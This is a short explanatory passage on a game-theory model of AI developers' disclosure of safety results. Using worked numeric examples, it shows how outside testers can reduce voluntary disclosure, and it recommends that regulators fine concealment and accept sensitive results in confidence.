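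A developer with a good result, which puts the chance at 60%, gains 10 points by disclosing. The tester halves this gain as well, to 5. If disclosing also loses the developer 7 points, for example because rivals learn about its methods, the developer would disclose without the tester but stays silent and relies on the tester when there is one. If neither hiding nor disclosing carries a penalty, the tester doesn't change the developer's choice, because disclosing a good result still brings a gain. In the full model, readers' view of silence also shifts, and Kartik and colleagues show that the pattern still holds. They assume that a sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief, which would not be true if the receiver were a regulator that can only approve or reject.

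Adding an outside tester can leave readers knowing less. Suppose half of all models are safe, a developer earns 100 times the probability that readers assign to its model being safe, and proving that a model is safe costs 40. Without a tester, a safe developer earns at most 50 by staying silent and 60 after costs by providing proof, so every safe developer provides proof and readers always learn the truth. Now suppose a tester finds the truth 70% of the time. Proof makes a difference only in the other 30% of cases, so it is worth at most 30. No developer pays 40 for it, and readers learn the truth only 70% of the time.

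This harm can't arise in the model when hiding results, rather than disclosing them, costs money. A regulator that brings in outside testers should therefore also make concealment more expensive by collecting fines for it, and make disclosure less burdensome, for example by accepting sensitive results in confidence.
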